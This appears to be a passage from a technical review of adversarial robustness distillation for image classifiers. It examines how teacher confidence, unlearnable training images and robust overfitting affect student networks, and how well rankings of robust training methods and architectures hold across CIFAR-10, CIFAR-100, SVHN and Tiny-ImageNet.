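| ARD | the student's cross-entropy on the correct label | $f_T(x)$ |
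| RSLAD | the distance from $f_T(x)$ to $f_S(x+\delta)$ | $f_T(x)$ |
| AdaAD | the distance from $f_T(x+\delta)$ to $f_S(x+\delta)$ | $f_T(x+\delta)$ |
| IGDM, added to AdaAD | the same as AdaAD | $f_T(x+\delta)$, and how fast the teacher's output changes |

Suppose a teacher model gives a picture a 90% probability of being a cat, and 60% after an attacker alters it. ARD and RSLAD train the student to answer 90% on the altered picture, while AdaAD trains it to answer 60%. Huang, Chen and colleagues designed AdaAD this way because they think a fixed target makes the student too smooth and lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures (*Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*).

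AdaAD's attack searches for the input where the student and teacher disagree most, which the student may still classify correctly. This makes larger perturbation budgets usable in training. When Huang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255, the AdaAD student's robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, slightly above its teacher's 51.79%. The rival methods fell below 40%.

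AdaAD is slower because its attack has to compute gradients through the teacher as well. In Lee and Chung's tests, RSLAD completed about 11 epochs an hour and AdaAD 1.2, so a 200-epoch run took 18 hours with RSLAD and almost seven days with AdaAD.

Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, add a term that compares how the two networks respond to a perturbation and its opposite:

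$$D\big(f_S(x+\delta)-f_S(x-\delta),\; f_T(x+\delta)-f_T(x-\delta)\big).$$

Robust networks are nearly linear over such short distances. For three robust CIFAR-100 networks, a linear approximation missed only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output under random noise of up to 8/255. Each difference is therefore about $2\,(\partial f/\partial x)^{\top}\delta$, and matching the differences pulls the student's gradient towards the teacher's without computing either gradient. Lee and Chung, following the original design, set the weight on this term to 1 on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100 and 10 on Tiny-ImageNet.

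### The teacher-size explanation

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, introduced RSLAD and found that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. They trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with each of six teachers. The student's robust accuracy was highest, at 51.49%, with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher whose own robust accuracy was 53.08%. It was only 50.27% with a WideResNet-70-16 teacher whose robust accuracy was 57.20%. They called this *robust saturation* and suggested that a small student cannot learn from a teacher that is too complex for it.

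Their evidence for this is weak. All six students scored within 1.3 points of each other, and the two largest teachers came from a different research group that had trained them differently, so the teachers differed in more than size.

Lee and Chung's 15 teachers provide a better test. The table labels seven of them with the surname of a paper's first author, as RobustBench does for each network.

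| Teacher | Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Teacher's robust accuracy | RSLAD student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | 56.94% | 52.21% |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| Carmon | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 59.53% | 49.56% |
| Cui | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 67.73% | 49.07% |
| Sehwag | ResNet-18 | 11 | 55.54% | 45.33% |
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 73.71% | 44.07% |
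| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 63.38% | 41.08% |

The Carmon, Cui and Gowal teachers have the same architecture, yet their students differ by more than eight points. The Sehwag teacher is no larger than the student, and it does worse than the Rebuffi teacher, which is 24 times as large. Across all 15 teachers, the student's robust accuracy has a correlation of about 0.1 with the teacher's parameter count and about −0.2 with the teacher's own robust accuracy, so neither is useful for choosing a teacher.

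AdaAD has the same problem. Huang and colleagues found that its student improved when they moved to a more robust teacher, but they compared only two teachers. In Lee and Chung's larger set of teachers, AdaAD students range from 42.87% to 53.24%, and the Chen teacher again gives the best result.

### Confident teachers and robust overfitting

What the poor teachers do share is confidence. One can measure a teacher's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities,

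$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

which is zero when one class gets everything. With 10 classes, a teacher that gives 99% to one class and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.08. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% give 1.03, and the maximum is 2.30. On images altered to fool the student, Lee and Chung found much lower entropy for the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers than for Chen and Rebuffi.

Students of the confident teachers do badly even though those teachers are almost always right. A teacher that puts nearly all its probability on the correct class gives its student little more than the hard label, and plain adversarial training on hard labels is prone to robust overfitting. Consistent with this, students of the Gowal teacher do about as well as models trained without a teacher. ARD, RSLAD and two related methods reach between 40.57% and 40.95%, averaged over three seeds, while plain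 adversarial training reaches 40.85%.

Distillation "hurts" on CIFAR-10 in the sense that RSLAD's students are less robust than TRADES networks. They are not less robust than networks trained on hard labels. TRADES networks learn from their own soft predictions, so Zi and colleagues describe TRADES as self-distillation. Comparing RSLAD with TRADES is therefore partly a comparison of two teachers, and a student's own uncertain predictions can be the better teacher.

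Lee and Chung link confidence to overfitting through *adversarial variance*, which measures how much a student's predictions under attack depend on its particular training images. They split the training set at random into two halves, train a student on each, attack both on the same test images, and compute the KL divergence of each student's probabilities from a geometric average of the two.

| Teacher | Adversarial variance | Fall in robust accuracy from best to final epoch (points) | Share of transferable attacks |
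|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0.006 | 0.15 | 98% |
| Rebuffi | 0.027 | 0.20 | 68% |
| Bartoldson | 0.083 | 5.44 | 20% |
| Gowal | 0.306 | 7.01 | 15% |

A second experiment is more convincing than the comparison of four teachers, which differ in too many ways to show that confidence is the cause. Lee and Chung mixed the correct label into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs in increasing proportions, which changed the teacher's confidence but nothing else about the training. As the proportion increased, the student's adversarial variance rose steadily, and its overfitting tended to rise too. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) had reported a similar result with RSLAD on CIFAR-10. More weight on the original labels raised the student's clean accuracy, and more weight on the teacher's labels raised its robustness.

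However, soft labels aren't enough unless they also reflect which wrong answers are plausible under attack. When Zi and colleagues replaced the robust teacher's probabilities with evenly smoothed labels, the student's robust accuracy fell from 51.49% to 47.88%. With soft labels from an ordinarily trained teacher, it fell to 42.87%.

### Attacks that also move the teacher

The last column of the table above needs some explanation. Let $\delta_S$ be an attack built against the student and $\delta_T$ one built against the teacher. Lee and Chung call an image *transferable* if

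$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

An image is transferable if the student's attack moves the teacher's answer closer to its answer under its own attack than to its answer on the clean image. Suppose a teacher that distinguishes cats from dogs gives 95% for cat on a clean picture and 55% under its own attack. The image is transferable if the student's attack lowers the teacher's answer to 60%, but not if it lowers it only to 93%. The teacher can still be right on a transferable image, and the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers are right on about 99% of images attacked through the student.

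Across the 15 teachers, the share of transferable images has a correlation of about 0.9 with the RSLAD student's robust accuracy, much stronger than the −0.2 for the teacher's robustness. But the share depends on the student as well as the teacher. An overfitted student may produce attacks that fool no other model, in which case the overfitting causes the low transferability.

Lee and Chung trained on all the data for 90 epochs with the Bartoldson teacher, then continued on only the 4,839 transferable images or only the other 45,161. The difference was modest, with robust accuracy of 44.00% for the transferable images and 43.05% for the others. Each transferable image seems to contribute far more to robustness than each of the other images, but training on all of them still gave the highest robust accuracy, 44.42%.

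SAAD therefore keeps every image and weights its loss by the teacher's entropy under the student's attack:

$$L_{\text{SAAD}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(f_T(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\,L_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the AdaAD loss with the IGDM term. In the entropy example above, the hesitant answer would get 13 times the weight of the confident one. Entropy replaces the transferability test because it needs no separate attack on the teacher. It is a rough substitute. A randomly chosen transferable image has higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-transferable one about 77% of the time.

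Lee and Chung also offer a lower bound to motivate the substitution. The transferability score (the left side of the inequality minus the right) is at least $H(f_T(x+\delta_S))+\log m$, where $m$ is the smallest probability the teacher gives any class under its own attack. They concede that the bound is of little use for overconfident teachers, but it can't identify a transferable image with any realistic teacher. With $C$ classes, the entropy is at most $\log C$ and $m$ is at most $1/C$, so the bound never exceeds the threshold of zero. The weighting therefore has to be justified empirically.

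The results there are good. With the Bartoldson teacher, SAAD cut the fall from best to final epoch from 5.44 points to 0.93. Without SAAD's other ingredients, adding the weighting to RSLAD with the Gowal teacher raised the student's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 42.22% to 50.46%, compared with 48.16% from weight averaging.

The weighting makes almost no difference when the teacher's predictions already have low confidence. With a larger Chen teacher, for example, SAAD reached 52.69% and IGDM reached 52.55%. Choosing a good teacher matters more than using SAAD. Plain RSLAD with the smaller Chen teacher (52.21%) beats SAAD with the Bartoldson teacher (50.34%). SAAD is most useful to someone who can't choose the teacher, or can't tell in advance whether it is a good one.

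### The same kind of teacher on two datasets

On CIFAR-10, RSLAD reaches 44.42% with the Bartoldson teacher, 2.0 points below TRADES, and 50.58% with the larger Chen teacher, 4.1 points above TRADES. Distillation can therefore help or hurt on the same dataset depending on the teacher, although this difference had seemed to separate CIFAR-10 from Tiny-ImageNet.

A fairer comparison between datasets would use teachers with the same architecture and training method. The IGDM experiments come close. Lee and colleagues used a Chen teacher, a WideResNet-34-10, on both CIFAR datasets, with ResNet-18 students throughout. Their SVHN teacher had the same architecture but was trained with plain adversarial training.

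| Change in robust accuracy from TRADES, in points | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | +2.40 | +3.72 | −2.50 |
| RSLAD | +5.04 | +4.92 | −2.33 |
| AdaAD | +5.70 | +5.79 | +2.19 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | +6.93 | +6.85 | +3.15 |

For three of the four methods, the gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 agree to within about a tenth of a point. Agreement that close must be partly luck, and the share of errors removed is still larger on CIFAR-10 (9.5% for RSLAD, against 6.3% on CIFAR-100). But CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, with a tenth as many images in each, and this made no visible difference to the points gained.

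On CIFAR-100, RSLAD's advantage over TRADES changed with the teacher. In Lee and Chung's experiments, the advantage was only 0.34 points with a teacher at 42.66%, but 4.74 points with a smaller teacher at 38.83% from the same research group as the first.

SVHN has 10 classes, like CIFAR-10, and ARD and RSLAD do worse than TRADES on it. The teacher is again a plausible cause. It was trained on hard labels, and its robust accuracy of 54.28% was only 3.5 points higher than the TRADES student's, so a student had little to gain from it. Repeating the SVHN experiment with a teacher that gives softer predictions would show whether the digits themselves play any part, but nobody seems to have done this.

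### Extra images behind the Tiny-ImageNet teacher

Lee and Chung (2026) list Wang and colleagues' code repository as the source of the Tiny-ImageNet teacher in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. Given this source and the teacher's robust accuracy, the teacher had almost certainly learned indirectly from ImageNet photographs.

Learning from ImageNet instead of Tiny-ImageNet alone improved the teacher by 7.9 points, which could explain much of RSLAD's 8.1-point gain over TRADES on Tiny-ImageNet. The student's accuracy is also suspiciously high for its size. At 53.18% clean and 21.42% robust accuracy, it nearly matches the much larger WideResNet-34-10 that Lee and colleagues used as a teacher on this dataset (52.54% and 21.78%).

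But extra images do not guarantee a gain. The Bartoldson teacher trained on 300 million synthetic images, and its students did worse than TRADES. A gain of this size is also possible without outside images. ARD uses the same attack as plain adversarial training, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the teacher's labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, the labels add 9.0 points. In the IGDM experiments, the Chen teacher's labels added 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 on CIFAR-100, while in Lee and Chung's experiments the Bartoldson teacher's labels added 0.8. By this comparison, the Tiny-ImageNet result looks like what a teacher with moderately uncertain predictions achieves on any dataset.

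The Tiny-ImageNet teacher is effective by Lee and Chung's own definition, although they class it as ineffective, along with the other teachers in their main experiments. They define a teacher as effective if its students beat TRADES by more than three points on average over six methods, and the Tiny-ImageNet teacher's students beat TRADES by 7.4.

The outside images probably account for part of the gain, but the published results don't show how much. Researchers could measure this by distilling from the network that Wang and colleagues trained without outside images, and by training a TRADES baseline on the ImageNet-derived images.

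### Images that a small network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) trace the harm done by correct, confident answers to particular training images. They trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds each for plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of four teachers. They took each network at its highest robust test accuracy and attacked it on the training images. An image is *unlearnable* for an architecture if all 60 networks get it wrong under attack, and *learnable* if all 60 get it right.

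| Network | Unlearnable, CIFAR-10 | Unlearnable, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 (18.0%) | 14,727 (29.5%) |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 (10.4%) | 6,867 (13.7%) |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 (3.4%) | 1,652 (3.3%) |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 (3.1%) | 1,559 (probably an error) |

(The last CIFAR-100 count is suspect because the paper gives exactly the same numbers of unlearnable and learnable images, 1,559 and 16,397, for both datasets.)

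On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 has more than three times as many unlearnable images as WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks learn most of the images that ResNet-18 can't, so most of these images can't be hopeless cases, such as mislabeled ones. The old teacher-size explanation was right that the student's limits matter, but wrong to measure the mismatch between teacher and student by the teacher's size.

The network can fit even the "unlearnable" images if training continues past the peak. To test what it gains by fitting them, Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of these images and trained a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training. The network still reached almost 100% robust training accuracy on them, and its robust test accuracy followed the same course as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of equally many learnable images did severe damage. For this network, the correct labels of the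 unlearnable images were apparently no more useful than random ones.

### How a confident teacher leads to memorised noise

The theory uses a simple model of this with two classes, $y=\pm1$. Each image consists of several patches. One patch contains a robust feature that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. Most images contain the feature $\mathbf u$, which the student can detect, but a few contain $\mathbf v$ instead, which it can't. Both teachers are robust. The "good" teacher can't detect $\mathbf v$ either, so it assigns each class a probability of 50% on those images. The "bad" teacher can detect $\mathbf v$ and assigns the correct class a probability near 100%.

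Let $z$ be the student's score for the correct class on an attacked image, $t$ the teacher's score on the clean one, and $\sigma$ the function that turns scores into probabilities. Differentiating the distillation loss with respect to $z$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=\sigma(z)-\sigma(t),$$

the student's probability minus the teacher's. Training then goes through these steps:

1. On images with $\mathbf u$, both teachers are confident. The student learns to detect $\mathbf u$, its probability approaches the teacher's, and these images stop changing the weights.
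2. On images with $\mathbf v$, the student sees nothing useful and stays near 50%. With the good teacher, the gradient is about $0.5-0.5=0$, so nothing more happens.
3. With the bad teacher, the gradient is about $0.5-1=-0.5$. It keeps pushing the student to raise its score on these images.
4. The only other thing in such an image is its noise, so the student memorises the noise.
5. An attacker can now add a pattern based on the memorised noise to a new image and overpower the student's response to $\mathbf u$.

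The student learns $\mathbf u$ from either teacher, but its robust error on new images containing $\mathbf u$ goes to zero with the good teacher and is at least about 50%, no better than guessing, with the bad one. Plain adversarial training fails in the same way, because a hard label is equivalent to a fully confident teacher's output. In the proof, the bad teacher's gradients differ from those of hard labels by an exponentially small amount. This is consistent with the near-identical scores of plain adversarial training and the Gowal teacher's students.

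Real networks show signs of the last step. Between the best and final epochs of plain adversarial training, a ResNet-18 lost its robustness on 10.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images. It still classified over 95% of those images correctly without an attack, so it had lost the safety margin but kept the useful features.

To test the whole explanation, Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets from learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust test accuracy fell with plain adversarial training and with distillation from the Gowal teacher, but stayed stable with distillation from the Chen teacher.

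They also used the idea to choose teachers. They measured the entropy of 19 CIFAR-10 teachers on images that a single adversarially trained network could not learn, and its correlation with the student's final robust accuracy was above 0.9. This test is practical because one can run it before any distillation. It is weaker as evidence for the theory, because a teacher with high entropy on these images probably has high entropy on many others too. To check whether the unlearnable images are the ones that matter, one could mix correct labels into a good teacher's outputs for those images only, and compare the result with doing the same for equally many learnable ones.

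### What the model simplifies

The student in the model has two layers, and its weights are constrained so that its output doesn't depend on $\mathbf v$. The theory assumes this limitation rather than deriving it from the size of the network. The good teacher's output of exactly 50% is also an idealisation.

The most questionable simplification is that the attacker may change only the patch with the feature during training, but everything at test time. Lee and Chung argue that if distillation fails even against this limited training attack, the teacher's labels must be the cause. But the failure could instead come from the limit on the attack. The model assumes noise smaller than the perturbation budget, so an unrestricted training attack could erase the noise and might stop the student from memorising it. Real networks overfit even under unrestricted training attacks, so some form of memorisation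 does survive them, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The proof also requires far more dimensions than real datasets have. The number of values per patch must exceed roughly the square of the number of images, which would be 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10, but a whole CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. The proof also assumes that the number of unlearnable images grows no faster than the logarithm of the dimension, whereas a tenth of CIFAR-10 is unlearnable for ResNet-18. The conclusions may well hold more widely, since a simulation with 200 examples and 100 values per patch, well outside the proof's conditions, behaved as predicted.

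### Which datasets should have more unlearnable images

The perturbation budget has the clearest effect. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung counted these unlearnable images at five budgets, and measured how far apart the students of four teachers ended up:

| Budget | Unlearnable images | Best student's robust accuracy | Worst student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 81.42% | 79.46% |
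| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% |

The choice of teacher hardly matters at a budget of 2/255, where there are hardly any unlearnable images, but it makes a difference of almost 14 points at 8/255. A dataset should also have more unlearnable images if its classes differ less relative to the budget, for instance because the images have low contrast or the classes are very similar. ImageNet's usual budget is 4/255, so the choice of teacher should matter less there than at 8/255, other things being equal, but Lee and Chung did not test ImageNet.

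The number of classes and the number of images per class have a less consistent effect. Going from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 raises the count of unlearnable images by 64% for MobileNetV2 and 32% for ResNet-18, but leaves it unchanged for WideResNet-28-10. The ResNet-18 increase also depends on the training method, and with plain adversarial training it is only about 7%, from 8,360 to 8,942. Having more classes and fewer images per class seems to create unlearnable images mainly for networks that already lack capacity.

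Tiny-ImageNet has by far the most training images that networks fail to learn. A variant of ResNet-18 could not learn 25,391 of the 100,000. This count is inflated because it comes from 30 networks instead of 60, so fewer networks had to fail on an image for it to count. But with plain adversarial training alone, where the number of networks is the same for each dataset, the share of unlearned images is still 42%, compared with 17% on CIFAR-10 and 18% on CIFAR-100. Tiny-ImageNet has more classes than CIFAR-100 and larger, more varied images, and the counts can't show how much each of these contributes.

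Distillation helps most on the dataset with the most unlearnable images. This fits the theory, because those images do the most harm to a network trained on hard labels, so a teacher with low confidence has more damage to prevent. Unlearnable images should therefore widen the gap between good and bad teachers in both directions. On Tiny-ImageNet, a teacher as confident as Gowal's should bring almost no gain over plain adversarial training, and an experiment with such a teacher would be a hard test of the theory.

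## Whether rankings of methods hold from one dataset to another

In Lee and Chung's main experiments, RSLAD beat TRADES on Tiny-ImageNet but lost to it on CIFAR-10. Researchers study how common such reversals are by retraining the same methods or network architectures on each dataset and comparing the rankings. In published comparisons, the rankings range from closely matching to partly reversed, and much of this variation seems to come from how much the methods or architectures differ from one another.

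### Rank correlation

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If $n$ methods have no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s ranks on two datasets, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared about twenty forms of adversarial training, most of them cheaper than training with PGD. Five of them had these robust accuracies under AutoAttack:

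| Method | CIFAR-10 | Rank | CIFAR-100 | Rank | $d_i^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 1 | 26.90% | 1 | 0 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2 | 14.41% | 5 | 9 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 3 | 26.64% | 2 | 1 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 4 | 26.29% | 3 | 1 |
| GAT | 49.15% | 5 | 22.06% | 4 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. NuAT accounts for all of the disagreement, since the other four methods keep the same order. Two random orders of five methods agree at least this well about 26% of the time, so this correlation is very weak evidence that rankings hold from one dataset to another.

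Some papers use Kendall's tau instead, which is the share of pairs of methods in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Here seven of the ten pairs keep their order and three do not, so tau is also 0.4, though the two measures usually differ somewhat.

### Five hundred architectures on nine datasets

In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) drew 500 convolutional architectures at random from a broad family and trained each from scratch, with standard training, on ImageNet and eight other datasets. They ranked the architectures by their error on clean images, and the rank correlation between ImageNet and the other datasets averaged only 0.19.

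They suspected that the number of classes affected how well a dataset agreed with ImageNet, because the dataset with the second most classes (291 insect species) agreed best. To test this, they made smaller versions of ImageNet, called ImageNet-X, with 100, 10, 5 and 2 randomly chosen classes, and retrained all the architectures on each. They then compared every other dataset with the version closest to it in class count.

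| Dataset | Classes | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with closest ImageNet-X version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (cracks) | 2 | 0.001 | 0.106 |
| Powerline | 2 | −0.436 | 0.294 |
| Natural (scenery) | 6 | −0.380 | 0.186 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 0.517 | 0.608 |
| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 9 | 0.476 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.104 | 0.450 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.476 | 0.595 |
| Insects | 291 | 0.967 | 0.950 |

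The paper reports that the average correlation rose to 0.507, although the eight rows average 0.500. For CIFAR-10, the correlation went from slightly negative to moderately positive. An architecture's rank on ten ImageNet classes is therefore somewhat useful for predicting its rank on CIFAR-10, but its rank on the full ImageNet is not.

Reducing ImageNet to ten classes also reduces the number of images, from 1.28 million to about 13,000. As a control, Tuggener and colleagues trained the 500 architectures on a version with all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each. This version's correlations with CIFAR-10, Powerline and Natural were somewhat higher than the full ImageNet's but far below those of the ten-class version, so having fewer images explains only a small part of the change. The control does not rule out an effect of similarity between classes, since ten random ImageNet classes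 are mostly unlike each other, whereas the full thousand include many breeds of dog.

Much of the reordering seems to come from the networks' depth. The next table shows how error correlates with total depth and width across the networks. A positive number means deeper or wider networks made more errors.

| ImageNet classes | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of error with depth | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
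| Correlation of error with width | −0.51 | −0.56 | −0.46 | −0.34 | −0.18 |

Depth helps slightly with 1,000 classes and hurts with five. On the three datasets where Tuggener and colleagues checked for overfitting (Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-100), deeper networks also had higher errors on the training images, so overfitting does not explain the harm there. The deeper networks may have been harder to train with the study's basic settings.

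The low correlation for Concrete means little because the errors were all between 0 and 0.5%, so chance probably decided most of the ranking. The CIFAR-10 result is more reliable. Its networks initially had errors of roughly 18% or more, but training them for 200 epochs instead of 30 brought the best error below 10% without raising the correlation with ImageNet.

### Adversarially trained architectures

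Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, found much closer agreement. Their benchmark, NAS-RobBench-201, covers 6,466 architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, a set of 120 ImageNet classes reduced to 16 × 16 pixels. They adversarially trained every architecture three times on each dataset at a perturbation budget of 8/255, for about 58,000 runs in all. The ranking of architectures by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was similar to the rankings on the other two datasets. They suggest searching for a robust architecture on a small dataset and then using it on a larger one.

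Adversarial training itself is probably not what makes the orders agree. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, had evaluated the same 6,466 architectures after standard training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy after standard training has a rank correlation of 0.97 with accuracy under PGD after adversarial training. The architectures that learn well in one setting thus tend to learn well in the other. (Accuracy under PGD after standard training correlates with it at only 0.38, probably because undefended networks are so close to zero at 8/255 that their order is mostly noise.)

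The rankings may also agree because all three datasets contain small photographs of everyday things. But rankings can agree even when the images differ. Tuggener and colleagues found correlations of 0.69 between CIFAR-100 and datasets of coral reefs and skin lesions, which look nothing like one another.

The narrow range of architectures seems more important. All 6,466 share the same skeleton and differ only in a small repeated block, whose six connections each use one of five operations. Tuggener and colleagues' architectures changed rank largely because of the depth and width of their stages, which the NAS-RobBench-201 skeleton mostly fixes. This would explain why going from 10 classes to 120 changed the ranking so little.

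Weak architectures also inflate the agreement between datasets. One of the five operations removes a connection. The best network with no connections removed has 48.3% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, and the best with four removed has 31.9%. Networks with so few connections will do badly on any dataset, and a large number of them can hide complete disagreement about the order of the good ones. If the best ten of 100 methods reverse their order from one dataset to another and the other 90 keep their exact ranks, the squared rank differences add up to 330, and the rank correlation is still 0.998.

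The order of the best architectures may not matter much in practice. In tests by Wu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the best architecture found by searching 150 at random had an average accuracy of about 47.1%, only a point below the best in the benchmark. When the order at the top does matter, a correlation computed only on the best few hundred architectures would be more useful. Another option is weighted Kendall's tau, which puts more emphasis on the order of the strongest models. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) uses it to judge predictions of how well pretrained networks will do on new tasks.

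### ImageNet progress on real-world data

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) clearly show the effect of weak competitors. They took 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (57% accuracy) to more recent designs (up to 83%), and trained them further on six datasets collected for real applications. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and schedule for each network.

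Across all 19 networks, better ImageNet accuracy went with better results on the new tasks. Among the networks above 70% on ImageNet, the relationship was much weaker:

| Dataset | Correlation | Points gained per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in human cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
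| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

Correlations tend to drop when the range of models shrinks, so the slopes in the last column are better evidence than the correlations. On four of the six datasets, a ten-point gain on ImageNet goes with a gain of half a point or less.

A flat slope could also mean that the models have reached the limit of what the dataset allows. Fang and colleagues checked this for eye disease using an online competition, where the maximum score was 1 and the winning entry scored 0.936. Their ResNet-50 reached 0.896 with more training data, larger images and stronger augmentation, and a deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890. Varying the colour and geometry of the training images raised the score by 0.03 by itself. The models could therefore still improve, but switching to better ImageNet architectures did not improve them.

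Kornblith and colleagues found that better ImageNet models gave consistent gains on 12 other datasets, including CIFAR-10. Fang and colleagues later found that all 12 consisted of images from the web. Most benchmarks for robust training have the same limitation. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are all collections of web photographs, so a method that ranks first on them could rank quite differently on medical or satellite images.

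### Robust training methods on three datasets

The gains discussed here come from training methods more than from architectures, and Pan and Yao compared methods directly. They used one of two closely related versions of ResNet-18 for each dataset, with three random seeds, the same training schedule for every method and no outside images. They conclude that the rankings are "broadly preserved" across datasets.

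That is only partly right. For the 20 methods that they tested on all three datasets, the AutoAttack results give these rank correlations:

| Datasets compared | All 20 methods | Without NuAT and ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Two unstable methods cause much of the disagreement. NuAT falls from second place on CIFAR-10 to last on both other datasets. ELLE is last on CIFAR-10 and seventh on Tiny-ImageNet, but its CIFAR-10 average of 32.5% has a standard deviation of 25 points, which would be consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. A model trained with a single attack step can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness in this way, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The last column is probably the better guide for methods that train reliably, but dropping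 methods after seeing their results overstates the agreement, and a tendency to collapse is a good reason to rank a method low.

Six of the best reliable methods (PGD with weight averaging, LIET, FGSM-PGI and three versions of FGSM-UAP) rank in nearly the same order on all three datasets, even though they are within about a point of each other on CIFAR-10. Their order on CIFAR-100 is the same as on CIFAR-10, and only two pairs of neighbours swap places on Tiny-ImageNet. But Pan and Yao helped to develop four of the six, and three of those are variants of one idea, so this is again a narrow comparison.

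Even when methods rank in the same order on two datasets, the size of their gains may differ. The next table shows each method's robust accuracy minus that of plain PGD training.

| Gain over plain PGD training, in points | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 6.16 | 5.46 | 2.73 |
| LIET | 5.66 | 5.20 | 2.84 |
| FGSM-PGI | 5.56 | 4.85 | 2.51 |
| GAT | 4.82 | 0.62 | −5.71 |
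| FGSM-PCO | 4.19 | −1.47 | −5.80 |
| NuAT | 5.77 | −7.03 | −6.84 |

All six methods appear to bring similar improvements on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet three of them help and three do serious harm. GAT and FGSM-PCO are stable on Tiny-ImageNet, with standard deviations of about 0.1 and 0.2 points, but they seem to be at a different point in the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. GAT's clean accuracy is about the same as plain PGD training's on CIFAR-10 but six points higher on Tiny-ImageNet. Different settings might restore some of GAT's robustness, and Pan and Yao do not describe tuning each method's settings separately for each dataset.

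The comparison also depends on the choice of baseline. The paper says that every method uses weight averaging and label smoothing, yet it lists PGD training both with and without averaging, so plain PGD training probably lacks at least one technique that the other methods use. PGD with weight averaging beats every other method in the table on every dataset, except that LIET leads it by 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

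Unequal tuning is a problem in a broader benchmark too. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained 229 models with 13 methods on seven datasets, mainly to study robustness to random perturbations. It kept the TRADES weight at 6 on every dataset, from MNIST to a 50-class version of ImageNet, but cut the weights for two similar methods, adversarial and clean logit pairing, from 1 to 0.01 and 0.3 on four of the datasets. A change in rank between datasets could therefore be due to the settings as easily as the images.

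On CIFAR-10 alone, the ranking of methods in *PRBench* was fairly consistent across architectures. TRADES and clean logit pairing were the top two methods under AutoAttack on five of the six architectures (a ResNet-18 and five vision transformers).

### Designing a fair comparison

To show that a method's gain depends on the dataset, an experiment has to measure the difference between two gains. Let $b$ and $m$ be the average robust accuracies of the baseline and the new method on datasets $A$ and $B$:

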